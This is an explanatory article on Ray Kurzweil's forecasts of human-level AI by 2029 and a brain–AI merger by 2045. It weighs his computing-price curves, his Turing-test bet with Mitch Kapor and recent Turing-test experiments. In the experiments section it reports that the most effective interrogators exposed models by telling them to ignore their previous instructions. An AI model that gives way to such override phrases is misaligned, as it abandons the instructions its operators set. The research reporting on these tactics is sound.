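# Ray Kurzweil's 2024 Guardian interview: human-level AI by 2029 and a millionfold intelligence by 2045

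## What Kurzweil said in June 2024 and what he meant

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has worked on artificial intelligence for more than sixty years. He built a machine in the 1970s that read print aloud for blind people and developed early speech recognition software in the 1980s, according to TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He joined Google in 2012, and in 2024 his title there was "principal researcher and AI visionary". He is best known for forecasts that give specific dates. The most famous are in three of his books. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out in 1999, *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005, and its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, appeared on 25 June 2024. That same month, the Guardian published an interview with him by the journalist Zoe Corbyn. This account relies on outlets that quoted the interview, chiefly ZME Science and PC Gamer's *Google's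 AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*, by the games journalist Rich Stanton.

### The two dates

Kurzweil told Corbyn that 2029 was still the right year for both "human-level intelligence" and artificial general intelligence (AGI). By human-level intelligence he meant AI with "the ability of the most skilled humans in a particular domain", and he expected it by then "in most respects". He thought a few skills might take some years longer, such as writing a screenplay good enough to win an Oscar and coming up with deep new philosophical ideas. He considered the date conservative, since Elon Musk had recently predicted it would take two years.

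Kurzweil also predicts that human minds will merge with AI by 2045, which he calls the Singularity. "We are going to expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045," he said. He expects this to happen through brain–computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a computer. Eventually, he expects these interfaces to be nanobots, hypothetical robots the size of molecules that would enter the brain through its capillaries without surgery.

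Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* explains the mechanism in more detail. The upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain where people do abstract thinking, would connect to computers in the cloud that would serve as extra layers of neurons. When this happens, in the 2030s, the machine part of a person's mind would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. Its capacity would keep growing exponentially and reach "many millions-fold" by 2045. "Singularity" is a metaphor from physics for a change too large to picture in advance, and Kurzweil adds that he doesn't expect the rate of change to become infinite.

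For Kurzweil, the Singularity requires people to merge with AI, so a superhuman AI in a data centre wouldn't count. In an October 2024 podcast, which the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates* reproduces, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why the Singularity would take until 2045 if AI matches every human by 2029 and keeps doubling. Kurzweil answered that AI beyond human ability would be like having more humans around, and "it's not the same thing as the singularity". He allows the extra years for the merger. He also rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff in which AI rewrites itself into something vastly smarter, and expects fast exponential growth instead.

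Kurzweil also expected that in the early 2030s people would reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress gives back a year of life expectancy for every year lived. He planned to leave a digital "replicant" of himself, an option he thought everyone would have in the late 2020s, and he had already made something similar from his late father's writings. According to *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article, he considered a universal basic income a necessity. His model for access was mobile phones, which started out expensive and bad but which about three quarters of the world's people now have. He also used phones to answer people who don't want machines in their heads, saying "they thought they didn't want phones either!" The comparison works better for price than for consent, because a person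 can leave a phone at home but not a machine in their head.

### What would count as being right in 2029

Kurzweil attaches the year 2029 to AGI, to human-level intelligence and to the Turing test, and he doesn't always keep them apart.

Kurzweil's plainest definition of AGI, in an email of 22 June 2024, was AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". With Corbyn, he used "human-level intelligence" to mean a higher standard, which is matching the best people in each field. An AI that writes poetry as well as an educated amateur would meet the AGI standard for poetry, but it would have to match the great poets to be human-level.

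In the Turing test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, left the details open. Kurzweil has a bet with Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, under their own rules, which he calls much harder than other versions. He also argues that a machine able to pass would have to hide much of its ability, since solving any maths problem instantly would reveal that it wasn't human. By that reasoning, a system that passed in 2029 would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields.

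Kurzweil defined AGI much more strictly to Corbyn than he did in the email. ZME Science quotes him defining it as AI that can do everything any human can do, "but to a superior level", and adding that it "sounds more difficult, but it's coming at the same time". This definition puts AGI above human-level intelligence, whereas the email puts it below. It also contradicts the rest of his answer. If the best screenwriters are still ahead of the machines in 2031, then machines can't yet do everything any human can, and AGI in this sense won't have arrived in 2029. The two statements are consistent under the email's definition, so it is fairer to hold him to that one.

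### The poets and 2032

He wrote that email because of a remark about poetry in his interview with Steven Levy, which WIRED published on 13 June 2024. Mind Matters (2024) reprinted the passage. Kurzweil was discussing how anyone will know that AGI has arrived. He said that ChatGPT's poems were not bad but fell short of the best human poets' work, and that he wasn't sure machines would close the gap by 2029, but "if it's not happening by then, it'll happen by 2032."

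Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, took this as a postponement. In *The Great AI Retrenchment has begun*, Marcus (2024) used it as evidence that expectations for AI were becoming more realistic. Kurzweil wrote to him on 22 June, "I have not revised and not redefined my prediction of AGI." He explained that equalling the best poets was "a higher bar for writing" than AGI required, and so might take longer. Marcus put the correction at the top of his essay and conceded that it "somewhat undermines" his thesis. In a separate post, Marcus (2024) praised Kurzweil for sticking to his position and repeated his own forecast that AGI will not arrive by 2029.

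The mistake was easy to make because the question was about AGI and the answer mentioned 2032. Under the definition Kurzweil gave Corbyn, it wouldn't have been a mistake. That definition requires an AI to do everything any human can do, including write poetry as well as the best poets, so a delay for poetry is a delay for AGI. His reply to Marcus holds only if AGI means the abilities of an educated person.

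### How old the dates are, and how big the claim is

Kurzweil first made the 2029 forecast in 1999, six years before the book to which Stanton traces it. By his account, he predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he repeated the prediction in 2005. In a radio interview on 14 June, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described the 1999 forecast as covering "the Turing test and also AGI". This changes the forecast less than it seems to, because an earlier statement, reproduced in Press and Appearances, has him equating a valid pass with "achieving human levels of intelligence". He treated the two as one milestone for years, which probably explains why he still switches between them. He arrived at 2029 by extending a curve of computing power per dollar.

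The 2045 date comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book. He has kept the date but changed how large an increase in intelligence he expects by then.

In TIME's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil* in 2010, Kurzweil said that by the 2040s people would multiply human intelligence "a billionfold". He said "millions fold" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, while he was still writing the new book. The book has "many millions-fold" in the text and "a millionfold" on the cover, and he also gave Corbyn the figure of a millionfold. Days later, according to Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI*, he described to the New York Times something "thousands of times -- or millions of times" more powerful than the brain.

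These differences are large even on his own terms. Going from a billion to a million means dividing by a thousand, which is about ten doublings. In his 2024 book, computing per dollar doubles roughly every sixteen months, so ten doublings take about thirteen years. A forecaster who took the multiplier from that curve could not cut it by a factor of a thousand without changing the date.

More likely, he isn't basing the millionfold figure on anything very precise. The book's introduction describes computational power growing by millions, which engineers can measure, but in the interview he is talking about intelligence and gives no unit for it. A brain with a million times more computing power wouldn't necessarily be a million times better at any particular task. "A millionfold" is best read as "beyond comparison", though readers in 2045 will be able to check whether the merger has happened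 by then.

### How people received it

Stanton made much the same complaint, less patiently. He called the millionfold claim "so abstract as to be essentially meaningless" and objected that nobody yet understands how brains work, let alone how to rebuild them. He didn't believe Kurzweil's assurance that the big companies put safety first. He conceded that Kurzweil might be right about everything, but closed by calling the philosophy "as mad as a badger in a cake shop". Part of this dispute is about whether anyone should want the merger, which evidence on computing trends can't settle. The objection about the brain is factual, and it bears directly on the 2045 prediction because the plan requires engineers to connect machines to the neocortex in fine detail within two decades.

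TIME was kinder. It put him on its 2024 list of the hundred most influential people in AI and called his predictions "eerily prescient", though it noted that he had wrongly forecast that dictation would dominate writing by 2009. It also credited his books with drawing Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Jan Leike, a leading researcher at the AI company Anthropic, into the field.

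The interview has kept circulating through a single Popular Mechanics article by Darren Orf, which quotes it. In 2024 the headline put the Singularity within 21 years. By July 2025 the article was circulating as Orf (2025), *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years*, and it appeared again that December as Popular Mechanics' *Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (2025). The Croatian reprint of 7 November 2026 gives 19 years. Someone updated the countdown but not the rest of the article, so Orf still describes Kurzweil as sticking to his "five-year" prediction for AGI. That prediction meant 2029 when it was made in 2024, but a reader who counts from the reprint's date will get 2031.

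Other outlets have presented old quotations as news. In September 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, on the Hungarian site itmania.hu, reported that Kurzweil had made another bold prophecy, then quoted his 2024 remark about combining natural and cybernetic intelligence. Such headlines are not evidence that he has revisited the forecast.

### What he has said since

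Kurzweil has since repeated both dates. At a Barcelona trade event in March 2025, he said AGI would arrive by 2029 and the millionfold expansion of intelligence in 2045. According to the transcript, he said of the second date, "Today, that is a conservative estimate." MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that in a lecture that October he again predicted the millionfold expansion in 2045 and the molecule-sized robots.

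TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes Kurzweil from a January 2026 podcast with Diamandis: "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." He thought people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028, and that by 2029 "everyone will accept it". General acceptance is a different test from any he had set before, and is harder to score. He then said that the next ten years would bring "my definition of singularity", with everyone "at least a thousand times more intelligent".

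Taken literally, that remark moves the Singularity to about 2036 and makes it a thousand times smaller. But TeamDay still gives his date as 2045, and so does Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, another summary of the same conversation. The 2024 book describes a stage in the 2030s when the machine part of the mind is thousands of times larger than the biological part. He seems to have called that stage the Singularity. The remark is too loose to count as a new forecast.

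His bar for AGI has risen more clearly. In a 2025 podcast summarised by TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he defined AGI as matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time". By January 2026, according to Lifeboat Foundation's summary, he meant expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them. He also dismissed the Turing test because passing it only shows the ability of an ordinary person, though two years earlier he had argued in print that a machine able to pass would outdo the best humans in most fields. He has kept the same date, so the higher bar makes his forecast bolder. In 2029, an AI could meet the standard in the email to Marcus but fail the definition Kurzweil now prefers.

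His most recent published comments on the merger are in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), from November. He argues there that humans are defined by extending their own thinking, but he gives no dates. The magazine identifies him as an adviser to Subsense, a brain–computer interface company, so he now has a professional tie to the technology his 2045 forecast depends on.

The forecast about ageing is the one whose date has slipped. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) records that at the South by Southwest festival in March 2024, Kurzweil predicted longevity escape velocity by 2029 for people who are diligent about their health. In his book that June he wrote "around 2030", he gave Science Friday a range of 2029 to 2035, and since 2025 he has settled on 2032. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that most of the relevant research is still in cells,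 animals or small early trials. An older forecast also missed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, observes that Kurzweil's successes cluster in computing and that his predictions about biology tend to run early. His 2029 forecast for human-level AI is about computing, but the 2045 forecast also depends on biology because it needs nanobots in living brains.

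## The case from computing trends

Kurzweil bases both dates on a chart of how much computing a dollar has bought since 1939. He has the trend roughly right, but it supports 2029 only loosely, and his original argument for 2045 now gives a date in the 2070s.

### The curve

Kurzweil explains the trend by the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, as when engineers use today's chips to design tomorrow's. The law is broader than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Computing was getting cheaper before the transistor existed, and Kurzweil expects some new technology to take over when transistors can't shrink any further.

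His chart plots the best price-performance over time, in computations per second per 2023 dollar, on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In 1939 a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second. By 2023 it bought 135 billion, he told Science Friday. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but those two numbers give about 19 quadrillion. The larger multiple matches a different endpoint, half a trillion, which Kurzweil gives in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. The discrepancy is about two doublings out of more than fifty, so it hardly affects the trend.

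The book's sixteen-month doubling fits its other main figure, that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, or about 13.5 doublings in eighteen years. Growth over the whole period was a little slower, with a doubling every eighteen or nineteen months. In *Will our children become cyborgs?*, polymath07 (2024), a blogger who spent his career making software run faster, read 18.4 months off the chart. He also noticed that the line is flat from 1978 to 1988, so Kurzweil was exaggerating when he called it "absolutely straight" on the radio. The last two points are Google chips that customers could only rent, so Kurzweil had to estimate their purchase price.

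Still, the trend has continued despite some reasonable doubts. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), reviewed Kurzweil's earlier book in *Singularity draft review*. He noted that the chip industry's plans covered only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain in computing power. Engineers found a way past that limit, as Kurzweil expected.

### What newer data shows

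Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles about every twenty months. Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months is equivalent to 68% a year, just above the top of that range.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Kurzweil. He plots the best machine available, while Epoch AI averages over everything people bought, and most of the money went to Nvidia, which charges high margins. It also covers only three years of an uneven trend. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. But a longer comparison gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was at launch in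 2016, a doubling about every twenty-one months. Kurzweil's pace looks somewhat fast. By 2045, a dollar would buy about twelve times as much computing at his rate as at Epoch AI's.

So far, AI has depended less on the falling price of computing than on companies' willingness to spend. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Spending can't keep growing at that rate until 2045, and when it levels off, growth in computing will depend much more on how fast the price of computing falls.

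The falling price of AI also supports Kurzweil's case. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. Chips are getting cheaper much more slowly, so a chart of hardware prices understates how quickly AI is getting cheaper.

### How Kurzweil got 2045

Kurzweil worked out the 2045 date in his 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument, which goes roughly like this:

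1. One human brain performs about 10¹⁶ computations per second (a 1 followed by sixteen zeros). Ten billion brains perform 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second.
3. The world will by then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. That buys 10²⁶ computations per second, so each year's new machines will match all of humanity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. Each year's new machines will then have a billion times humanity's capacity.
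5. The early 2030s are too soon to count as the Singularity, because intelligence won't have expanded profoundly enough. A billionfold is enough, so the Singularity comes in about 2045.

The last step is the weakest, because AI Impacts could find no reason why the event should happen at a billionfold. Adding computing capacity equivalent to every human brain each year already sounds disruptive, and Kurzweil puts that in the early 2030s. A billionfold might work as a point by which something dramatic should surely have happened, but that wouldn't show when the event will happen. AI Impacts also raises a smaller problem, that he counts the computing capacity produced in a year when he should count the total in use. His forecast also requires the software to be ready in time, which he doesn't derive from the hardware figures.

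The growth rate is a bigger problem. Between steps 2 and 4, the computing that $1,000 buys grows a billionfold in about fourteen years, which requires a doubling every five or six months. Kurzweil could assume this in 2005 because he expected the growth to speed up. Fourmilab's review of the 2005 book describes the forecast as "faster than exponential", with the exponent itself growing. The 2024 book instead has a straight line, with a doubling every sixteen months.

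With those newer numbers, the argument gives a much later date. If a dollar bought 135 billion computations per second in 2023 and that figure doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ in about 2076, or around 2090 at Epoch AI's rate. A tenfold larger budget would bring the 2076 date forward by less than five years. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity," but by the 2005 calculation we are about thirty years behind. He has since reduced the predicted increase in intelligence from a billionfold to a millionfold, which is easier to reach by 2045, but he chose that date using the old threshold.

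### The price of a brain, and 2029

In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of one human brain by around 2020, according to Fourmilab. He estimated that capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which still cost about $74,000 in 2023. But polymath07 noticed that the 2024 book lowers the estimate to 10¹⁴, which reduces the price to about $740 and makes the old forecast look nearly right.

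The lower figure is defensible because nobody knows the right one. Published estimates run from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. One of the most careful estimates is by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts. His main method starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At one to a hundred calculations per signal, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software (*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, 2020). Kurzweil's new figure is a tenth of that but still within Carlsmith's range.

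Kurzweil has a good reply to this uncertainty, which is that exponential growth makes up for large errors. Being wrong by a factor of a hundred would delay his forecast by only nine years. He adds that if 10¹⁴ isn't enough, machines will soon be able to simulate the proteins in every neuron. But one estimate in the AI Impacts collection, for simulating the brain down to its chemistry, is 10²⁵, and at sixteen months per doubling, getting there from 10¹⁴ would take almost fifty years.

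Kurzweil's explanation of the 2029 date is harder to follow. He told Science Friday that matching human ability would take "about a trillion calculations per second" and that this would happen in 2029. But that speed is a hundredth of the book's estimate for a brain, laptops reached it years ago, and it cost about $7 in 2023. The figure makes sense only as a trillion calculations per second *per dollar*. On that reading, his forecast is on track, since a dollar should buy that much by about 2027 if computing gets cheaper at his rate, or 2028 at Epoch AI's.

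When a dollar buys a trillion calculations per second, a brain's worth of computing, 10¹⁴ calculations per second, costs $100. But Kurzweil gives no reason why AI should reach human level at that price and not when it cost $740 or $74,000. Governments and large companies could afford the hardware well before then. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2020, as Carlsmith notes. That is forty times even the older estimate for a brain.

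The software was missing, and so was the computing needed to train it. Cheap hardware matters most in training, because developers have to run a system many times before it works well. The AI company DeepMind, for example, had its program AlphaGo Zero play about five million games of Go. The curve therefore gives Kurzweil a reason to expect rapid progress in the 2020s, but not to pick 2029 in particular.

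### Working out the millionfold

A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, or 26.6 years at sixteen months each. At that rate, a machine equal to one brain in 2023 would be a million times as powerful by 2050. But Kurzweil expects at least a thousandfold increase as soon as people connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes another 13.3 years, so reaching a millionfold by 2045 requires reaching a thousandfold by about 2032.

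That is earlier than Kurzweil's own timetable. In the article promoting the book, he expects nanobots to make the connection in the late 2030s. If people gained the thousandfold increase in 2038, they would reach a millionfold in about 2051.

These dates assume that people keep spending the same amount. Someone who spends more gets there sooner, so it helps to ask what a million brains' worth of computing would cost in 2045. The answer depends on how fast prices fall and how much computing a brain needs. These estimates all start from 135 billion calculations per second per dollar in 2023:

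| Price-performance doubles every | Brain = 10¹⁴ | Brain = 10¹⁵ | Brain = 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months (Kurzweil) | $8,000 | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| 1.7 years (Epoch AI) | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 24 months | $360,000 | $3.6 million | $36 million |

On Kurzweil's assumptions, the hardware for a millionfold mind in 2045 would cost about as much as a used car. With his older estimate for the brain and a two-year doubling time, it would cost $36 million, and only the very rich could have their own. People could lower their cost by sharing the hardware and paying only for what they use. In either case, some people could afford this much computing in 2045, so the price of hardware doesn't rule out his date.

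### Does more computing mean more intelligence?

The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about a millionfold since the 1990s. Computers have become far more capable, but it would be strange to say they are a million times more intelligent.

Kurzweil answers that the added layers of neocortex would change how people think. In his view, each layer handles more abstract ideas than the one below it, and the size of the skull limits how many layers a person can have. He says more layers would allow thoughts that no one can have now, such as picturing shapes in eleven dimensions.

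The history of neural networks gives Kurzweil some support. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built a one-layer network called the Perceptron that could recognise printed letters but failed when the size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would fix this, but died in 1971 without testing the idea. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that a Perceptron couldn't tell whether a drawing was in one piece, and neural network research lost most of its funding. Many-layered networks became widely used only in the 2010s, after computing per dollar had grown about 2.8 billionfold since 1969. Adding layers let machines solve problems they couldn't solve before, and cheap computing made the layers practical. But engineers trained those layers together for a purpose, and a brain that has grown up without extra layers might not be able to use them.

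In October 2026 Quiggin reposted his old review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always twenty years away. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, whose date was forty years away in 2005 and is nineteen years away now. The review makes a better point, that many problems give diminishing returns. In weather forecasting, Quiggin wrote, each steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. If most problems are like that, exponentially cheaper computing produces only steady progress. A reader pointed out that he had used the wrong mathematical term for such problems, and he admitted it, but the argument doesn't depend on the term.

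Recent data fits this pattern. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI ability, and the best score has risen by a steady fourteen points a year since September 2024, while the computing used for training has grown exponentially. This is inconclusive because a point on the index has no natural size, so fourteen points could be a small improvement or an enormous one. But it is evidence against assuming that a million times the computing gives a million times the intelligence.

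Quiggin also asked how cheap computing affects the economy. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how much more people buy when the price falls. If the price halves and people buy more than twice as much, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and could eventually transform it. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and computing becomes a nearly free service in an otherwise ordinary economy. He thought the elasticity had been close to the dividing line between these cases for decades.

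Quarterly spending on the AI chips that Epoch AI covers rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, even as each dollar bought more computing power. But companies are buying those chips in the hope of future revenue. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) doubted that the revenue would come. He thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, in which case investors would lose most of their money. Such losses would matter for Kurzweil's curve too, since chipmakers need buyers to pay for each new generation of chips.

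### Connecting the machines to brains

Even if Kurzweil is right about computing prices, his 2045 forecast also depends on a way to connect that computing to people, which his chart doesn't cover.

Kurzweil's nanobots are still hypothetical, and he isn't consistent about their size. In other accounts they are as small as molecules, but in the article promoting the book he describes "electronics the size of red blood cells". A red blood cell is thousands of times wider than a small molecule. Larger devices would presumably be easier to build but harder to get into the brain, because capillaries are barely wide enough for blood cells. The devices would then have to find their places in the neocortex, pick up signals from its neurons and send them wirelessly to the cloud.

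They would also have to carry a great deal of information. The optic nerve, which carries signals from one eye to the brain, has about a million fibres, according to Carlsmith. A connection that let distant computers work as part of someone's cortex would probably need far more channels. With a narrow connection, the person would just be using a very powerful computer, much as people already do, rather than merging with it as Kurzweil predicts. Marcus writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that this merger clearly hasn't happened.

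Polymath07 doubted that an interface could even double a person's capacity. He complained that Kurzweil focuses on the neocortex, says too little about the cerebellum, which holds about three quarters of the brain's neurons, and overlooks the limbic system, without which people can't make decisions. He also wondered when the human brain would stop mattering. If the machine part has a million times the capacity of the biological part, the brain supplies about a millionth of the total, and Kurzweil would need to explain why the result is still an enhanced person and not an AI with a person attached.

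## The 2029 date against AI systems and other forecasts

When Kurzweil first published the 2029 date in 1999, many observers thought machines would never reach human level. As of late 2026, some well-known forecasters think he is too cautious. AI can now solve mathematical problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve, but it still fails at some things that ordinary people find easy. Kurzweil's bet on his forecast has not been settled.

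### Large language models as confirmation

In his book, Kurzweil treats large language models (LLMs), systems such as GPT-4 that learn to produce language from huge amounts of text, as a sign that 2029 is on track. His main evidence is that AI keeps surprising the experts. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, thought a machine that could describe an image was at least twenty years away, and Google showed one the next month. AI experts surveyed in 2018 put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. The forecast on the website Metaculus was between the 2040s and the 2050s when Kurzweil began drafting the book, but by May 2022 it had reached 2029. It later touched 2026, which left him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

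This shows that the other forecasters came to think their earlier dates were too late. It's weaker evidence that Kurzweil is right, because they moved to his date after seeing the same systems he cites.

LLMs also aren't the kind of AI Kurzweil expected. In 2005 he thought the software for human-level AI would come from reverse-engineering the brain. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. He concluded that the software would be ready when the hardware was. AI Impacts objects that he never put brain science and hardware on the same timescale, so even fast progress in brain science could have been too slow.

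He had described this plan three years earlier in Wired. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) quotes him saying that engineers would build a hierarchy of self-organising systems, "based largely on the reverse-engineering of the human brain", and then educate it hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person. He rejected programming in human knowledge link by link. He deserves some credit, because LLMs do organise themselves during training, and reading a large part of the internet is a kind of very fast education. However, the models' designers didn't need to reverse-engineer the brain to build them.

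If a machine meets Kurzweil's standard in 2029, he will have the date right and an important part of the explanation wrong. The explanation may not matter much, because cheap computing makes many approaches practical, and he could say that one of them was bound to work at about the right time. That defence is reasonable, but we couldn't tell from one correct date whether it was true or he was just lucky.

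It would also be weak evidence for the 2045 forecast. In the original plan, brain research would produce both human-level AI and the knowledge needed to connect AI to the neocortex. LLMs have delivered much of the AI without that research, so their success is no evidence that we are closer to knowing how to make the connection.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

The Turing test is the part of the forecast that Kurzweil has bet money on. In 2002 Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the test by 2029. Wired gave the stake as $10,000. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), their entry on the Long Bets website, lists $20,000, presumably $10,000 each. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

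Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and they choose the third member together.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
3. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
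4. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
5. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

The computer must meet both conditions before the end of 2029. The ranking is harder than it looks because even a perfect imitation of a person would sometimes land near the bottom by chance, just as one of the foils has to. A session includes at least three rounds, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must win, so the committee may disagree about the number.

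The bet still appears to be open, and Kurzweil can call for a session early if he finds the funding. Barnett (2020) put the question to Metaculus forecasters in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

### What the Turing test experiments found

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. They weren't just guessing, because they chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

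Those scores depended on instructions telling both models to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. Jones and Bergen don't think this matters, because developers could train a model to behave that way by default. They also point out that the model had to seem more human than a real person, which is hard to do with tricks alone.

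Kurzweil has rejected a persona like this before. In 2014 the promoters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old writing in a second language, which excused its mistakes. *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed* quotes the warning he had already given in *The Singularity Is Near*, that early claims of a pass would not withstand scrutiny from "knowledgeable observers, probably including myself". GPT-4.5 is far more capable than Goostman, but the persona of a shy teenager who answers in five words would be hard to keep up in a two-hour interview.

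The judges would also differ from Jones and Bergen's interrogators, who mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre or told the model to ignore its previous instructions. Kapor sits on the committee that picks the judges, and he would presumably want people who know these tactics.

In a more recent experiment, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, came closer to the length of the test in the bet. They ran 36 games in Finnish that May, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had less Finnish than English to learn from. The judges' final verdicts were right in 47% of cases, wrong in 44% and undecided in the rest. The model, not the researchers, wrote the instructions for its role.

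But the typical judge asked only five questions, partly because everyone had to judge one game while answering questions in another. The sample was also so small that the experiment could have produced this result even if judges in general were right 35 percentage points more often than they were wrong. The result is good evidence that judges can't easily spot the machine, but it doesn't show that they can't spot it at all.

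Both experiments weaken Kapor's argument more than they help Kurzweil win their bet. Kapor told Wired that a computer without human experiences couldn't fool a smart judge who asked about them. His essay *Why I Think I Will Win* adds that much of what people know is tacit and isn't in books, so a machine that learned by scanning a library would give itself away. An LLM is close to that machine. Yet Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least useful for identifying LLMs, and in Finland, judges who looked for signs of a body and physical surroundings did no better than chance.

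Kapor's best hope of winning the bet may be specialists. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or training. A spoken test would also help him, if the bet allowed it. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best system for a human 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real speakers.

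The time limit matters less than one might expect. *Who are you?* (2026) reviews an older game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot and recognised the bots 60% of the time. Today's models do better over a much longer conversation and have three years left to improve, so Kurzweil has good reason to be optimistic.

### What AI could do in late 2026

A machine can pass for human without meeting either of Kurzweil's standards. His AGI must match an educated person at every cognitive task, and he sets a higher bar for human-level intelligence, which must match the best people in each field.

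The strongest evidence for Kurzweil's forecast comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most important open problems in the theory of computing. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems known. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In mathematics, AI has reached the higher of Kurzweil's two standards three years before his 2029 date.

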